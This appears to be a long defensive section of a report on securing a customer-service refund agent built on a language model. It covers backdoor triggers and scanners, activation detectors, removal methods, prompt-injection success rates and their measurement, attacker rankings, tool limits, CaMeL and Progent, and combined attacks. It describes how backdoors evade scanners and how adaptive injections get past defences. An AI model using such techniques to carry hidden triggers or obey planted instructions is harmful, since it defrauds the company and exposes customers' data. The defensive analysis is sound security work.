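A company that uses a hosted model can only send prompts and read the answers. If it sends 10,000 prompts and sees no bad behaviour, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.03%. But an attacker who knows the trigger will include it in their prompts, and the failure rate on those may be close to 100%.

Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. The gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 8 × 10^15 sequences of three tokens. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take over 250 years. Triggers can also take forms other than a short string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several strings scattered through a conversation, and others that activate when the buyer fine-tunes the model. A test of the model as delivered can't find the second kind.

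High detection rates in behavioural studies can mislead. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report that comparing the meaning of a model's answers with that of normal answers caught 85% of cases with no false alarms. They tested one model with a known backdoor, so the 85% must be a share of its answers. It is weak evidence of how often a tester would find a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

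Behavioural tests are still worth running on inputs the company expects. Testing the refund agent with ordinary claims would reveal a backdoor triggered by the word "refund". The company can also repeat its tests after fine-tuning the model and with the date set forward.

### Reconstructing the trigger

With the weights, a defender can search for the trigger more cleverly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three common properties of backdoored models:

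- They tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so prompting them with the template's special markers can make them repeat parts of those examples.
- Their attention concentrates on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the prompt.
- Incomplete versions of a trigger often work too, so a search doesn't have to find the exact string.

The scanner extracts memorised text, cuts it into candidate triggers and ranks them by their effect on the model. It needs the model files, but no clean copy and no training. Khilar reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, and calls this the state of the art among methods that run the suspect model. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights.

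The scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and Microsoft says it may miss other kinds of trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. The edit by Yin and colleagues involves no training on poisoned examples, so the model has none to repeat. Before relying on a scanner, an assessor can try it on the poisoned models released with *ToxScreen*.

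### Watching the internals for a trigger

Other detectors inspect the activations while the model processes a prompt. They need access to the running model, and they can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so they suit monitoring better than inspection before purchase.

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a triggered prompt scores higher than an ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple linear formula achieved over 99%, although the data used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested harder cases. Two standard detectors did little better than guessing on a trigger that depended on context, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

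A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the operator gets about 1,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger. What the detector looks for also matters. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a Latin phrase made a model switch from English to French, but detectors that checked the middle layers for language still classified the text as English.

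### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data is a tempting precaution because it requires the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Li and colleagues tested it and several other defences on Llama 2 7B. CROW fine-tunes the model so that its activations change smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a trusted model alongside the suspect model and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the trusted one does.

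The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over five attacks. Li and colleagues report 96% for jailbreaks without a defence, but the figures they averaged are identical to their results for sentiment classification. The table instead uses 84%, which comes from their main jailbreak results.

| Defence | Trigger causes a refusal | Trigger causes a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
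| Clean fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
| Compression of the weights | 82% | 83% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

Clean fine-tuning more than halved the success of one kind of backdoor but had no effect on the other. In newer results from Das and colleagues, CROW had little effect on the attack with the strongest negative bias. The average negativity score rose from 0.37 to 0.39 in one version of that attack and fell from 0.48 to 0.44 in another. CROW also substantially lowered the general knowledge score across the attacks. CleanGen brought the bias closer to normal with little loss of ability, but the operator has to keep two models in memory and trust one of them.

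Input filters may help if the trigger looks out of place. Yin and colleagues tried two on their edited Llama 3 8B, and the better one reduced the rate of harmful answers from 53.5% to 10.6%, which is still about ten times the original model's rate.

Finding the trace of a backdoor doesn't show how to remove it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found that internal features which detect a trigger don't always control the response to it. A company that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model with a clean copy if one exists.

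If the company has to repair the model, it should test the repair with both the exact trigger and near misses. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, training a model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that near misses no longer set off the behaviour but the real trigger still did.

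## Ranking the attacks and placing defences

A company has to decide which attacks to test for and defend against first. Published success rates can't settle this alone, because each one assumes that the attacker already has the access the attack requires. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts, but only after the attacker had placed 100 million tokens in the training data. Injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.4% of single attempts, and anyone with an email account can make an attempt. The danger depends on three quantities:

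expected harm = P(access) × P(success | access) × harm per success

Experiments usually measure only the second, and they measure it in ways that are hard to compare.

### Why success rates don't share a scale

The number of tries can matter more than the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG, the gradient search, on 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time will get at least one in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model,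 though with a different judge.

Testing with fixed attacks can rank models' safety in the wrong order. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live web pages and tried them on seven browser agents, with 1,024 tasks each. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.1% against Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then let other models rewrite each failed injection using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 65% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 had looked safer but was the more vulnerable of the two. Some of the increase comes from having 64 attempts instead of one, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of rewriting.

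Results also depend on the model and how it is deployed. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a warning in the prompt lowered the attack success rate over ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%, but the model had just 1.5 billion weights. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards.

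An attack that counts as a success may also do little harm. A backdoor that produces gibberish does far less harm than one that runs a command. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of supposedly harmful prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps.

Finally, the judge makes mistakes. If it catches a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, then a true success rate α appears as

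measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. The judge has t = 90% and f = 30% on the first system, and t = 76% and f = 16% on the second. It is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rate is 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

### A checklist for comparing two figures

Two success rates are comparable if both tests:

- give the attacker the same access and the same knowledge of the defence
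- allow the same number of attempts, with the same number of answers per attempt, and count successes the same way
- either both adapt the attack to the target or both replay a fixed set
- pursue the same goal, and one that would do real harm in the deployment
- attack the same model version with the same tools, settings and safeguards
- use a judge whose errors someone has measured separately on each system and each attack.

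Differences in the number of attempts are the easiest to fix. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios that resist the first k adaptive attempts. If two tests record when each scenario first failed, an assessor can compare them at the same k, even if one test ran longer. Most other mismatches require a new experiment. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reran two jailbreaks, limiting each to five answers per request, but it also had to change the number of searches, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the limit.

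### Ranking the refund agent's attackers

The table rates the main attackers of the customer-service agent. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has published tests of these attacks on an agent that issues refunds.

| Attacker | Getting access | Success with access | Duration | Who is harmed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who deceives the agent | Very easy | Unknown until tested; can retry | One conversation | The company | Low for one plausible claim, high for many |
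| Sender of an email with planted instructions | Very easy | Low per attempt on the best models | One conversation; longer with a memory | The company, and customers whose data the agent can read | Medium, if someone checks tool calls |
| Employee who can change the prompt or refund limits | Few people | Almost certain | Until someone reverses the change | The company and all customers | Medium |
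| Supplier of agent software | Hard | Almost certain | Until the company removes the code | The company and all customers | Low |
| Intruder in the serving system | Hard | Almost certain | Until someone restores clean software | The company and all customers | Low |
| Person who alters the weights before download (self-hosted only) | Hard at the official publisher, easier through a volunteer's copy | High | Until the company replaces the file | The company and all customers | Low in ordinary tests, almost certain with a clean copy to compare |
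| Person who plants training text | Easy to post, hard to get into the corpus | Very low for refunds | The life of the model | Users of every product built on it | Low |

For the hosted version, the deceitful customer ranks first. This attacker needs no technical skill, gets money directly, and can see from each reply what to try next. The sender of a planted email ranks second. This attack is just as easy, but the sender usually can't see how the agent responds, and current models resist most single attempts.

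There is now evidence that people plant injections outside laboratories. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's scans of a public web archive found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Chen and colleagues built 32,187 of their test cases from injections that a browser agent had encountered on real pages. They selected these injections from pages that had already raised suspicion, so the count doesn't show how common injections are.

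Employees come third. They would almost certainly succeed, but there are few of them and the company knows who they are. Suppliers of agent software come next, followed by intruders at the model provider, who are harder for the company to check but have many targets more valuable than one shop's refunds. People who plant training text come last, because they would have to influence a refund function whose name they don't know.

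With self-hosting, the top two attackers keep their places, although customers can now practise attacks on their own copy of the model. The largest change comes if the company downloaded a compressed model from a volunteer and never compared it with the official release. Whoever made that file then belongs in third place, above the employees, because one bad file affects every customer and ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor. Once the company compresses the official weights itself, this attacker falls almost to the bottom. The serving system also moves up if it reuses cached passages across customers, because one customer could then influence another's answers.

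The company doesn't have to address the attacks in ranked order. Comparing file hashes takes minutes, so the company should do it first, even though deceitful customers are the larger danger.

### If the agent can't issue refunds

If the company takes away the refund tool, the agent can only recommend a decision, and an employee makes the payment. The deceitful customer then drops down the list, because they have to convince a person as well as the agent. They drop less if the employee approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them.

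The sender of a planted email moves to first place if the agent can still look up orders and send messages, because a successful injection could send a customer's address to a stranger. The intruder in the serving system moves up to second, because they can read everyone's correspondence whether or not the agent handles money. Employees and software suppliers who can reach customer data still rank just below.

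If the agent also loses the ability to send messages, planted text can still mislead whoever reads its summary. Such attacks are easier. In Chen and colleagues' test, attacks that only had to change the answer succeeded on 41% of tasks against Sonnet 5, compared with 8% for attacks that had to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Removing tools therefore reduces the harm from each successful attack far more than the number of successful attacks. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, likewise describes a browser assistant as low-risk if it can only summarise, and as a high-impact target if it processes payments.

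### Matching defences to stages

A defence works best at the stage where the attacker's change enters.

| Stage of influence | Defences | What they stop | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input context | Limits on tools; separation of trusted and untrusted content | Forbidden actions, whatever the text requests | False facts, misleading answers, and harm within the limits |
| Loading and serving | Signed files; a separate copy of the serving program for each customer | Altered plugins and shared cached data | A malicious file with a valid signature; an intruder with administrator rights |
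| Computation of a single answer | Comparison of activations with a clean copy; checksums on cached data | Steering vectors and flipped bits | Small changes, and code that can falsify the check |
| Training | Records of where data came from; hashes of datasets and weights | Replaced web pages and altered downloads | Text that was malicious from the start; a dishonest publisher |

Limits on tools belong in the first row, but they also contain damage from attacks in the other three rows. A payment system that blocks refunds above $50 will block them whether a planted email, a steering vector or a backdoor caused the request. The check has to run on a machine the attacker doesn't control, because an intruder in the model's process could remove a check that runs there.

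### Limiting what the agent can do

The refund agent's limits can be ordinary code. The payment system can check that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the money goes back to the original card. If it also allows at most 20 unreviewed refunds a day of up to $50 each, an attacker can take no more than $1,000 a day through the agent, even if every attack on the model succeeds.

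General agents need more flexible rules. Progent checks each tool call against rules that allow or forbid it, and a language model can write these rules for each request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as already authorised, to trick the model that updates the rules. This attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

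With the defence in place, the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty and colleagues caution that their attack may have been weak, since its softer wording probably made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for a company that builds this type of defence. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found something similar with an automated attacker. Of five defences that had stopped all or nearly all of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack, let 28% of the adaptive ones through.

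### Separating trusted from untrusted content

CaMeL uses two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools the agent uses and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values for the program, but can't change the program's steps. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks that source before a tool uses the value. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

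A fixed program can still receive false values. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers who write text that looks like the boundary between two fields of a record, so that the model mistakes part of an email's body for, say, the sender's address. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 40.7% with a system that plans before it acts. The rate was 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% when CaMeL also tracked where values came from. Most of CaMeL's benefit therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model.

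Separation also works better for some jobs than others. A refund decision has to depend on what the customer wrote, so the company can't keep untrusted text out of it. The company can still take facts such as the price and the delivery date from its own database instead of the email. If the database can't show whether a parcel arrived damaged, a person has to review the claim or a spending limit has to cap the loss.

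### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. In March 2026, Villa and colleagues, whose team includes a Microsoft researcher, proposed a framework in which a guarantee would cover every practical attack by someone with a stated set of capabilities. They call any system that learns from data and then answers prompts an AIOracle. A rule φ decides whether an answer is acceptable, given the prompt and the context. The system is p-complete if its answers satisfy φ with probability at least p when nobody is attacking. It is ε-secure if no attacker with the stated capabilities and realistic computing power can raise the failure rate by more than ε:

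Pr[unacceptable answer under attack] ≤ (1 − p) + ε

With p = 95% and ε = 1%, at most 6% of answers would fail, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Villa and colleagues also prove a result about access control. One part of the system, the "creative" oracle, proposes an answer or action, and a "boring" oracle accepts or rejects it. If the two parts are acceptable with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then the whole has

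p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

Two parts at 95% therefore guarantee only 90%. If each is also 1%-secure, at most 12% of outcomes fail under attack. Each added check reduces usefulness because it can wrongly reject good answers. The actual loss of usefulness may be larger than the formula implies, because the bound only holds if a justified rejection counts as an acceptable outcome. An agent could thus have a high p and still leave many requests undone.

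The framework also limits how accurate a classifier can be if it keeps its training data private. Let ε now be an attacker's advantage over guessing when they see the trained classifier and try to tell which of two examples was in its training data. After training on n examples, the classifier can tell cats from dogs with probability at most 1/2 + nε. With a million examples and an ε of one in ten million, that is 60%. With an ε of one in a million, the bound exceeds 100% and restricts nothing, so privacy conflicts with usefulness only when the privacy requirement is extremely strict.

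Villa and colleagues ran no experiments. They acknowledge that no program can implement φ for a general assistant, because nobody can fully define a useful and harmless answer. Without φ, nobody can calculate p or ε. The framework is more practical for narrow rules. The refund company can define φ as "the payment complies with the refund policy", program most of it, and measure how often its checker makes mistakes. Proving that ε is small against all attackers would still require a checker simple enough to analyse, which is a good reason to use code instead of a second language model.

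### Resistant models or limited systems

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Some favour training models to ignore hostile text, while others assume that attackers will sometimes control the model and favour limiting what it can do.

Models have become more resistant. In November 2025, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, found that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. By September 2026, the success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.0% within 15 tries. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't measure the size of the improvement. Chen and colleagues' test offers a fairer comparison. The same adaptive attacker succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. Resistance is also the main protection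 against misleading summaries, because limiting a model's tools doesn't prevent them.

Narisetty and colleagues argue for limiting the system. They point out that programmers ended SQL injection by separating commands from data, after years of trying to recognise malicious input. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks support this view, since they broke most of the model-based defences tested. The evidence that system limits do better is encouraging but weaker, because it comes from tests with older or smaller models and fairly simple attackers.

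The limits may also reduce usefulness more in practice than tests suggest. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions in outside content, such as a request to log in before paying. On these tasks, CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Progent did too, because it is hard to write accurate rules for many tools.

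The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether someone can list the permitted actions in advance. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a document says. Rules are hardest to write for such requests, so a general assistant has to rely more on the model's resistance. A refund agent has a short list of permitted actions, so limits on what it can do deserve priority. Employees who use it can also reduce the risk by asking it to "list the claims in this email" instead of "deal with this email".

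### Layers that fail together

Bengio and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, in the product and in monitoring after release, so that one can stop what another misses. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% get through. But if an attack that beats the first layer has a 50% chance of beating each of the next two, 2.5% get through, 25 times as many.

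Failures of different models are strongly correlated. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 27.7%. If the agents had failed independently, all seven would have failed on only about 12%. Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, failed on about 314 tasks, and the other six also failed on roughly nine out of ten of those. The attacker wrote separate text for each agent, whereas a single text would have to get past every model in a layered system. But Dziemian and colleagues found that single texts often work against several models too, especially texts that had worked against the strongest model. Adding a weaker language model as a second reviewer may therefore help less than its own test results suggest.

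The same model can serve as a second layer of defence if it is separately asked to classify pages before acting on them. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages as safe or hostile, and separately had them work on the same pages as agents. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the page as hostile, so a separate classification step could have stopped many of these attacks before the agent acted. The 74% partly reflects weak models that flag nearly everything, and even GPT-6 Astra flagged about 14% of clean pages. An attacker who knew about the classifier would also write text to get past both the classifier and the agent.

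The most useful additional layer is one that fails for different reasons from the existing layers. For example, no wording in an email can change a spending limit in the payment system, although a programming error could. An assessor can look for shared weaknesses by listing what each layer depends on. If the agent, the classifier and the program that writes the rules all use the same model on the same server, one altered weights file could disable all three.

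### Attacks that combine two access levels

An attacker with two kinds of access, or two attackers with one kind each, can do things that neither kind makes possible alone. The game by Villa and colleagues allows for such combinations, for example altering training data and later choosing the context, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

Several combinations are realistic for the refund agent:

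- A supplier implants a backdoor in the weights, and an accomplice emails the trigger.
- A plugin's author weakens the model's refusals with a steering vector, and a customer then makes a request that the original model would have refused.
- A fraudster plants a phrase in the company's fine-tuning data through legitimate claims, then uses it in a false one.

Testing each access level separately would miss all three. Five access levels make ten possible pairs, but an assessor can start with those in which one attacker prepares something the other can activate. For each of these pairs, the assessor assumes the preparation has succeeded and measures what the second attacker gains. To test the third combination, for example, the company can fine-tune a private copy of the model on claims that contain a chosen phrase, then check whether the phrase makes false claims more likely to succeed.

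To test its refund limits against every combination that works through the model, the company can replace the model with a simple script. For each email, the script requests the largest refund to the least suitable account and tries to split large refunds into small ones. The amount that leaves the test account is how much the company could lose if all its other defences failed.
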